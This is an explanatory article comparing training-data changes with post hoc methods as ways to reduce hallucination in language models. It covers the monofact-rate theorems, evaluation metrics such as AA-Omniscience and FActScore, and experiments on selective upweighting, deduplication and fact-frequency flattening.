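# Training data versus later interventions as ways to reduce hallucination in language models

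## What counts as a fabricated answer and where developers can intervene

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. People use these models to look up facts, summarise reports and draft legal or medical documents. The models sometimes state false things in the same fluent tone as true ones, when a careful person would admit to not knowing. Researchers use the terms "hallucination" and "fabricated answer" for a fluent statement, offered as fact, that is false or that the model has no basis for. For example, a model hallucinates if it names Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*, which Denis Villeneuve directed.

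Developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing the composition of the training data, meaning which facts and answers it contains, how often each appears, and how they relate to what the model already knows. They can also use post hoc methods, which leave the model's knowledge roughly as it is and change what happens afterwards. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; final version February 2026) calls training-data composition "a primary lever for hallucination control" and a simple, interpretable alternative to complex post hoc methods that operate on a model's internals. It bases this on experiments in which changing how often facts recur cut hallucination by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy.

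### False, baseless or unfaithful

An answer can meet one half of the definition without the other. A model that repeats a wrong birth date from its training data gives a false answer that has a basis, while a model that guesses the date correctly gives a true answer without one. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge a model's output only against the material the model has had access to, so the repeated error is not a hallucination and the lucky guess can be one. Miao and Kearns judge by truth alone, and count any generated statement outside the set of true statements in the domain as a hallucination. Their training data contain only true facts, so their models have no errors to repeat, and the two definitions disagree only about lucky guesses. Models trained on the open web do have errors to repeat. Cleaner data would help with those, for reasons that have little to do with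 how often each fact appears.

Most tests compare an answer with a reference answer. In practice, then, they count falsehoods and let lucky guesses pass as knowledge.

It also matters whether a claim is about a document the user supplied or about the world. Suppose a user pastes in a company report that puts revenue at €4 million, and the model's summary puts it at €5 million. The summary is unfaithful to the report, even if the company really earned €5 million. If the report is wrong and the summary repeats its figure, the summary is faithful but false. Bang and colleagues call the unfaithful summary an intrinsic hallucination, and use "extrinsic" for output that conflicts with the training data and that the user's input can neither support nor refute. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online rendering of a safety document from the AI company Anthropic, similarly separates factual hallucinations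 (wrong citations, wrong dates, invented events) from input hallucinations.

The argument about training data mostly concerns claims about the world that a model makes from memory. Unfaithfulness to a document becomes relevant again with retrieval, because the developer gives the model documents to answer from and the model can misread them.

### Where each method acts

A model's facts come mainly from pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time, so a fact that appears thousands of times in the text affects them far more than one that appears once. Developers can intervene here by choosing which texts to include and whether to remove duplicates.

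The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a text predictor learns to respond to questions by imitating example answers to example prompts. Developers can adjust the data at this stage in two ways. They can repeat a small subset of the examples so that the model puts more probability on them (selective upweighting), or they can restrict the example answers to claims that the model can already recall (knowledge-aligned fine-tuning).

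In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Abstention training teaches a model to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It can use fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning or both.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed while it answers users. As it processes each prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a claim is fabricated. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Retrieval works outside the model, finding documents when the question arrives and adding them to the model's input.

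The line between data methods and post hoc methods is blurred. Abstention training also uses training examples, and it counts as post hoc only because it mainly changes when the model answers, not what it can recall. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey organised by the stages of a model's life, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) instead call any change to upstream data or training "prevention" and any repair of a generated output "mitigation". Under their scheme, both abstention training and changes to data composition would be prevention. They also caution that causes can compound across stages, for instance when gaps in the training data combine with an unstable way of picking tokens at answer time.

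How much Miao and Kearns are claiming depends on which methods count as post hoc. Their examples are steering with a truthfulness vector, asking follow-up questions that expose invented citations, and suppressing the parts of a network that contribute most to fabrication. They write that such methods "address symptoms" and leave the statistical causes alone. Their examples don't include abstention training or retrieval, so a data method could outperform every method they list and still do worse than one of these two.

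### Measuring fabricated answers

Comparing the methods requires a score, and the usual scores rank models differently. For example, three models might each answer or abstain on the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 45. Model C gets 30 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 68.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
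| Accuracy: right answers, out of all questions | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 10% | 3% |
| Net score: right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 0 | 45 | 28 |

A and B have the same accuracy, although A gives ten times as many false answers. Accuracy also favours guessing, since a guess might score and an abstention never does. C ranks first on all three error rates, but B ranks first on the net score, which lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer. That weighting is a choice. If a wrong answer does as much harm as k right answers do good, B scores 50 − 5k and C scores 30 − 2k, so C overtakes B only when k exceeds 20/3, or about 6.7. A student revising for an exam would do better with B, while C might be safer for questions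 about drug doses.

C loses coverage, the amount of correct information a model provides. A method can improve every error rate in the table just by making a model decline to answer more often, so an error rate reported without coverage is weak evidence that the method works.

The last two rows of the table follow Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who built a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They give the model no documents or search tools, and instruct it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). For a question about the heating value of coal coke whose reference answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The measures are:

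- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score, or Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues concede a weakness in the net score. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. No model came close to abstaining on every question, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of them.

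Bang and colleagues instead divide wrong answers by the number of questions attempted, and report refusals separately. Their results for models from 2024 resemble A and C. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 45%. But Llama declined 57% of the questions and got only 32% of the total right, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 53% right. Bang and colleagues treat these refusals as failures because nearly every large model has Wikipedia in its training data. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species, where declining is the correct response. Llama's tendency to decline, which hurt it on the Wikipedia questions, helped it here. It answered as if the invented thing were real 7% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

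Long answers need another approach because a single biography can mix twenty true claims with five false ones. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits a text into short single claims and computes the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. A refusal contains no claims, so this share is undefined and evaluators have to choose how to score it. Some leave refusals out, while others count them as fully supported, which gives each refusal a perfect score. If each of the 100 questions above called for a one-claim biography, models A, B and C would score 50%, 91% and 94% with refusals left out, and 50%, 95% and 98% with refusals counted as supported. Both methods rank C highest even though it supplied 20 fewer correct biographies than A or B. A FActScore gain should therefore be reported with a count of supported claims, or at least a refusal rate.

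### Leading models in late 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

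Subtracting Fable 5.2's published net score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience sense, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57% (rounding allows anything from 51% to 63%). The same calculation for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier gives wrong answers on 31% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the hallucination rate did not fall. The question sets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the improvement came from greater knowledge rather than better abstention.

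The hallucination rate can rise as a model gets better. If model B learned the answers to 40 of the 45 questions it had declined, it would have 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 abstentions. It would give no more false answers than before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 50%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Per hundred questions, that is at least a dozen fewer right answers than Fable 5.2, and at most about four wrong answers compared with Fable's twelve. A buyer choosing between Carbon and Fable 5.2 faces much the same choice as between C and B.

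LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third on that list at 8%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%. A model of that size can store few of the facts in the test, and MiniCPM5-1B scored 1% because it declined almost every question it could not answer.

The laboratories' own documents are harder to compare because they use different tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so answering more questions brought no clear gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI checked whether the new model's response contained any error and whether it repeated the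 flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Neither of OpenAI's two measures penalizes a model for declining to answer, so part of the gain could come from Astra declining more often. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives "barely any details" on the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items.

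The newest language models hardly ever cite works that do not exist, according to a study by Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague. Губайловский describes the study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 article for the Russian magazine TechInsider. The researchers collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published from 2022 to 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had all but disappeared from the newer models. Reusing old prompts may overstate the improvement, because developers have had years to train against well-known failures. Invented references are also unusually easy to catch, since anyone can look up the title. Fable 5.2 answers about one AA-Omniscience question in eight incorrectly, and most of those errors are harder to notice, such as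 a date, name or number that looks right.

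## Why facts seen only once lead to errors

The case for changing the training data rests on a theorem about rare facts, which Miao and Kearns designed their experiments to test. The theorem relies on an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is 200/1,000, or 20%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. To see why it works, suppose we remove one record at random. Its species is missing from the other 999 only if the bird was one of the 200, which happens 20% of the time. The next bird is in almost the same position, since it is also a random draw compared with about 1,000 others.

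The method works regardless of how many species there are or how common each one is, but the records must be independent draws from the same population. If the birdwatcher wrote down every record twice, no species would appear only once, yet the next bird would be just as likely to be new.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the same reasoning to facts instead of birds. The monofact rate is the share of training observations that state a fact seen exactly once. It estimates how often future text will state a fact that the training data did not contain. If 1,000 observations consist of 200 facts seen once and 80 facts seen ten times each, the monofact rate is 20%, even though 71% of the distinct facts occur only once.

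### The Kalai-Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from must state falsehoods at about the monofact rate. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model that has learned the rule can get them right even if nobody has written them down.

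The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Documents are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, and each contains at most one statement of the relevant kind.
- The training data contain only true statements.
- Many more of the possible statements are false than true.
- The training data give no hint about the rest: every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.
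- The model generates text without a prompt.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where

- the hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false
- MF is the monofact rate
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, a number from 0 to 1
- s measures how rare truth is: there are at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one
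- n is the number of training documents
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, for instance 0.01 for 99% confidence.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala use the term differently for a text generator, which is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. To compute Mis, they group statements by the probability the model gives them and replace each statement's true frequency with its group's average. Mis is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities.

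A model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose half of its output is spread evenly over 1,000 statements about people's lunches. Half of real text also consists of statements from this group, but only ten of the 1,000 are true, and only those ten appear in real text. The average probability of a statement in the group is the same for the model and for real text, so the group adds nothing to Mis, even though 99% of the model's statements about lunches are false.

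The proof goes roughly as follows. About a fraction MF of future text will state facts that are not in the training data. A calibrated model gives about the same share of its output to unseen statements, and Mis limits how far that share can fall short. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that share is false. The third term in the bound allows for lucky guesses and for a side effect of the grouping, and the fourth allows for error in the Good-Turing estimate.

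If 200 of 1,000 observations are facts seen once and miscalibration is 0.08, the floor on the hallucination rate is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%, before subtracting the last two terms. But the sampling term is about 0.20 at 99% confidence, which puts the floor below zero, so the theorem guarantees no minimum rate. With a million observations and the same rates, the sampling term shrinks to 0.006 and the floor is about 11%.

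Miao and Kearns call the last two terms negligible for realistic data sizes, but the term with s does not depend on the amount of data. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, which makes that term about 0.82 at 99% confidence, enough to cancel the floor. The term drops below 0.01 only when there are at least 30,000 false statements for each true one. Statements about lunches easily meet that condition because so many combinations of person, dish, place and day are possible.

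No general theorem could prove a minimum hallucination rate much above the monofact rate (MF). Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at a rate of at most MF. It usually repeats a memorized fact and, with probability MF, picks an unseen statement at random. Real models can hallucinate more often.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact, and the minimum hallucination rate varies widely between types. If half of all posts about lunches describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles recur in CVs, catalogues and reference lists, so the theorem does not require a calibrated model to invent them. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.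 They also note that collecting more data may not reduce the monofact rate, since in many power-law distributions a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows.

### From generating text to classifying it

The 2023 theorem does not account for users asking questions or models declining to answer, both of which matter in practice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds both and derives the result for rare facts from a more general link between generating text and judging whether text is valid.

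Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

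generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability of those same statements in real text. It compares the model with real text only at that threshold. With prompts, V and E are the numbers of possible answers to each question.

Suppose users ask for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. The model has learned 800 of the dates and guesses evenly among all 365 days for the other 200 people. Each of those guesses has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels the 200 real birthdays invalid. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, which gives a misclassification rate of 10%. The calibration gap is zero, so the error rate must be at least 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model gets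 19.9% of the answers wrong.

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements make up only half of the test. In real text, 20% of the probability falls on birthdays that the model rejects. A calibrated model puts the same share of its own output on answers below the threshold. A correct answer there has at most a 1/364 chance per question, so the rest of that output must be wrong.

The link also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, since anything that makes validity hard to judge sets a minimum rate of generation errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Models read text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. If the two models had similar training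 data, the difference came from the model rather than the data.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and that a text either states it or says "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

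If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The term 2/E is only 0.5% for birthdays, whereas the 2023 bound was useless for them at the same confidence. The sampling term is larger than in the 2023 bound, at about 12% with a million examples and 0.5% with a billion.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, explains the idea on which the proof depends. A model's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so we can treat those answers as if they were chosen at random after training. No training method can then do better than guessing those answers.

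Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not by itself solve the problem. Suppose 10% of the texts that raise the question of someone's birthday contain "I don't know" instead of a date. A model that matches those texts will answer "I don't know" 10% of the time about people it has never read about, and make up a date the other 90%.

### How a model can escape the bound

The bounds in these theorems apply to base models, which have gone through pretraining only and keep producing statements in the proportions they learned. They do not make hallucination inevitable for all systems. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models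 can abstain when uncertain.

Pretraining pushes the calibration gap towards zero because it rewards a model for giving real text a high probability. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, it could improve its score by multiplying all of their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Training should already have made this simple adjustment if it is able to.

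Later training can undo this by making the model miscalibrated, and under the 2025 theorem abstention is a form of miscalibration. Suppose the model that learned 800 of 1,000 birthdays declines to answer about the other 200 people. It then makes no errors, but real text does state those 200 birthdays, so the model no longer matches the text. Its calibration gap is 20%, enough to cancel the floor on errors. The model is still very well calibrated in the everyday sense, since it answers only when it has learned the birthday, but it is miscalibrated as an imitation of text. Accordingly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated".

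OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, fits this pattern. Its probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the theorems use a different kind of calibration from the one measured on four-option questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training mostly because tests are scored in ways that reward guessing.

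### Rules to learn and facts to memorize

The bounds on rare facts depend on how often a fact appears and set no limit on how much a model can store. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when storage is limited. They imagine a long list of plausible claims, of which a random few are true, and a model that sees every true claim in training. Since no true claim is missing from the data, the Good-Turing argument gives no reason to expect errors.

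The model then scores each claim and accepts those above some threshold. If it accepts every true claim, and its scores carry at most R bits of information per fact about which claims are true, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^(−R) of the false ones. This result holds in the limit where true claims are very rare. Each extra bit per fact halves the minimum fraction. At 5 bits the minimum is 1/32, or about 3%, so if there are 1,000 false claims for every true one, the model accepts at least about 31 of them.

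A model can lower this floor by accepting fewer true claims. If it accepts only a share a of them, the floor is 2^(−(R + h)/a), where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. At 5 bits per fact, a model that accepts half of the true claims has a floor of 1/4,096, or 0.02%. A stricter threshold makes the model accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, and it cannot make up for missing information. Limited storage space could also account for the invented references, since a model may be trained on a title many times and still not retain it.

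Much real knowledge follows from rules, which take less room to store than the facts they imply. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that has learned this rule does not need to store the third fact. Xu and colleagues split the information that a model retains about its training set into three parts: the rules, the atomic facts that no rule supplies (such as who Alice's father is), and "excess memorization", a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. Excess memorization does not help the model separate true claims from false ones. If the total is fixed, rules and excess memorization leave less room for atomic facts, which raises the lower bound on false acceptances.

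Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small models trained from scratch on artificial facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The training set contained every atomic fact and a varying number of facts derived from rules. The researchers set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted the false atomic claims that also passed. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share of derived facts to do well, while larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. Adding rules led to more false acceptances, even with model size and the numbers of atomic and derived training facts held fixed. The experiments do not measure the three parts of the retained information directly, and the task is far simpler than open-ended writing. Still, they suggest that a model can run out of room even when its training data includes every fact.

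### Two ways to lower the floor

Since the floor is roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration, a developer can lower it by reducing the number of facts seen only once or deliberately making the model less calibrated. In the worked example, cutting the once-seen facts from 200 to 100 lowers the floor from 12% to 2%. Raising miscalibration from 0.08 to 0.18 has the same effect. Miao and Kearns tested both methods.

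Reducing the monofact rate in the theorem's sense means changing the source of the data, for instance by finding more independent texts about each fact or choosing a subject with fewer one-off facts. Copying documents does not count, because it can bring the number of once-seen facts down to zero without teaching the model anything new. Selective upweighting also copies examples, so it has to work through miscalibration, which is how Miao and Kearns present it. Deleting every document that contains a one-off fact would also bring the count to zero, but the model would know less, and users could still ask about the missing facts.

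One-off facts may also be useful. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement absent from the training data. They drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, since some scientific conjectures are much more plausible than others. If each plausible conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make about one discovery per hallucination.

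To test the idea, they trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries, but the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer of a research assistant would probably mind losing some discoveries, though a developer of a reference tool might not.

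A different weakness of deliberate miscalibration is that it lowers the floor on the hallucination rate without necessarily lowering the rate itself. A model that always repeated one false sentence would be almost as miscalibrated as possible, and always wrong. To reduce errors, probability has to move from false statements to true ones or abstentions. Selective upweighting aims to move it to facts the model has learned well, and abstention training aims to move it to "I don't know".

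Both methods therefore act on the same term of the bound, which weakens the idea that only changes to the training data can address the statistical causes of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala concluded that well-pretrained models may need later training to stop inventing the kinds of facts that tend to appear only once. They saw more room for changes to pretraining to reduce invented references, since the training data already repeat the facts about real ones.

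## Changing how often facts appear in the training data

Miao and Kearns first tested the theorem on models simple enough to let them calculate the monofact rate, the miscalibration and the hallucination rate directly. They then tried the same approach on small neural language models, where the results varied more.

### Film facts and bigram models

The researchers took 20,000 film facts from the database IMDb and wrote each one as a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, for example "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". They gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts can account for most of the copies. They then drew 5,000 training examples from the enlarged pool. When the distribution was very unequal, a few films filled most of the training set and hardly any film appeared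 just once, while a more equal distribution produced mostly examples that appeared only once. This procedure changes how common each fact is in the training data, so it changes the monofact rate in the sense that the theorem requires.

They trained bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the entry before it, in proportion to how often each option followed that entry in the training data. After "Science Fiction", a bigram model can pick any year that followed "Science Fiction" in training, regardless of which film it is describing. It might date *Dune: Part Two* to 1982, the year of *Blade Runner*. All of its false statements arise this way, by joining pairs that do appear in the data.

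Each model generated 5,000 statements, and a statement counted as hallucinated if it was not among the 20,000 true facts. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 45% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 80%. In the final version of the paper, which covers the full range, the hallucination rate reaches about 50% at a monofact rate of 100%.

Hallucination stayed well below the monofact rate, which the Kalai-Vempala bound allows only if the models were already miscalibrated. At a monofact rate of 80% and a hallucination rate of 45%, the gap is 35 points. With 5,000 examples and 99% confidence, sampling error can account for about 9 of those points, and miscalibration must account for the rest. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration grew with the monofact rate before they intervened.

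Hallucination rates were low when film frequencies were most unequal partly because models trained mostly on a few very common films mostly generated statements about those films. The test included no prompts about rare films.

The relationship was much weaker when the numbers of copies followed a bell curve. The monofact rate then never fell below about 70%. A high rate is expected because, if all 20,000 films were equally common, about 78% of 5,000 random draws would be of films drawn only once. An earlier version of the paper reports the same contrast for Google's Gemini, which received over 1,000 invented statements in its prompt. Hallucination rose with the monofact rate when the rate ranged from 10% to 90%, but the researchers found no relationship within the narrow range that the bell curve allowed. Lowering a high monofact rate by a few percentage points might therefore not reduce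 hallucination.

### Selective upweighting

To reduce hallucination at a fixed monofact rate, Miao and Kearns made the bigram models less calibrated. They trained a model as before and chose some of its training examples. For each one, they added one to the count of its opening actor and to the counts of its five adjacent pairs, then rescaled all the counts into probabilities. This has the same effect as training on a second copy of the chosen examples, so it adds no new facts.

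A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the training set lists ten science-fiction films once each, all from different years. The model gets everything right up to the genre and then picks one of the ten years at random, so 10% of its statements are true. If we add ten more copies of one film, that film makes up 11 of the 20 examples. The model then starts with that film and picks its year 55% of the time each, which raises the share of true statements to 32.5%. For each of the other nine films, the chance of the right year falls from 10% to 5%. If asked for the year of each film in turn, the model would still average one right answer in ten. It makes fewer errors because it produces more statements about the film it gets right most often.

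In the real experiment, repeating 312 of the 5,000 examples (about 6%) sharply raised miscalibration, and hallucination fell. The effect was largest for training sets with many one-off facts, where the earlier version of the paper reports reductions of up to 50%. As the number of repeated examples approached 5,000, both measures returned to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

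A close replication found a smaller effect. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained bigram models on 200 statements, each linking an invented person, food and place, and added ten copies of each chosen fact. Hallucination showed only a "modest, nonmonotonic decrease", meaning that it did not fall steadily as they repeated more facts. Their setting was easier in one respect, because 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements were true, which gave a random splice a fair chance of being right. Their training sets were also far smaller, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the set-up.

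### Fine-tuning on biographies

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned neural language models on biographies and repeated a subset of the examples. The reduction of about 40% was in T5-Small, a Google model with 60 million parameters, at a monofact rate of 27.65%. Hallucination fell by only 8–10% in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, from 2019, and only when the repeated examples came in the first stage of training. Repeating them in the last stage made GPT-2 hallucinate more. Accuracy stayed stable when hallucination fell.

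The paper reports significant results in six of eight configurations, but the significance test it presents covers miscalibration and KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The test confirms that upweighting changed the models' probabilities, which is weaker evidence than a test on the hallucination rates would be.

Repeating an entire training set has no effect on a bigram model, but a neural network adjusts its parameters further on each pass. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, for three or five passes over the same chemistry examples. Its calibration error then grew with the monofact rate, whereas after a single pass it had barely changed with that rate. Developers therefore cannot use the bigram experiments to decide how many repeats a large model needs, or when to add them.

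Miao and Kearns did not test any post hoc method on the same models. Their description of training-data composition as a simple alternative to such methods is therefore based on how little work upweighting takes and on the size of its best result.

They also acknowledge that upweighting could bias a model towards the repeated material, and compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified one internal feature of its model so strongly that the Golden Gate Bridge kept appearing in unrelated answers. Evidence from larger models supports the concern. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained several existing models further on sentences about pairs of people. They kept the total at 40 sentences per person but varied how often each person appeared with a given keyword. In all nine runs, the models came to prefer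 the answer they had met more often. The effect was about ten times stronger in Ministral than in Llama, so an amount of repetition that barely affects one model could distort another.

### Removing duplicates and adding them back

Upweighting goes against normal practice, since developers usually try to remove duplicates from training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, explains that deduplication improves generalization and makes models less likely to reproduce their training text word for word. Deduplication also protects privacy, because attacks that extract private text from a model succeed mainly on passages that appear repeatedly in the training data, and retraining on deduplicated data makes these attacks much less effective.

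*Merlin* (2026), a paper about removing duplicates from models' inputs, cites figures from earlier research. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting repeated passages cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Between 7% and 22% of the text in the three collections they examined was duplicated. Other researchers found that memorization rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Slightly altered copies contribute about 0.8 times as much as exact ones, so changing a few words would do little to reduce memorization.

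Miao and Kearns argue that developers should reconsider aggressive deduplication, but their results don't require anyone to stop removing duplicates from pretraining data. Most duplicates on the web are accidental, such as copied news stories and website boilerplate, and there is no reason to expect them to be the facts a developer would choose to reinforce. The earlier version of the paper suggests putting selected duplicates back after pretraining. A developer could therefore deduplicate the web text first and later repeat a small set of public facts that someone has checked. A wrong or private fact in that set would do more harm than usual.

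### Storing more facts in a small model

A developer can instead make the frequencies of facts more equal. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026), a paper from Apple, shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can store, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear far more often than others.

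Suppose a model has 8,500 bits to spare for storing birthdays. Picking one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so the model could store 1,000 birthdays exactly. If the data contain 2,000 birthdays and the model divides its capacity evenly among them, it has 4.25 bits for each, enough to narrow a birthday down to about 19 dates. By guessing among those, it gets about 105 of the 2,000 right. If it had been trained on only half of the people, it would have gotten 1,000 right. A real model doesn't spread its capacity this evenly, so the gain from removing facts is much smaller.

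The Apple researchers choose what to remove using only the training loss, which measures how improbable the model finds each piece of training text. According to the general-reader summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts the model cannot learn and puts more emphasis on rare facts that it can. The researchers pretrained a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters on Wikipedia text with labelled facts. With their selection method, it memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training, matching the number memorized by a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. Its general language ability did not suffer.

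Selective upweighting makes frequencies less equal, while the flattening used by Ye and colleagues makes them more equal. Both can help because they improve different quantities. Upweighting raises the share of true statements in what a model generates freely, by shifting its output towards facts it has learned well. Flattening raises the number of facts the model can recall when asked. In the ten-film example, repeating one film more than tripled the share of true statements but left average accuracy on direct questions unchanged. A tool that answers questions about many obscure people would gain more from flattening. If users ask mostly about famous people, equal frequencies might waste capacity on facts they rarely ask about.

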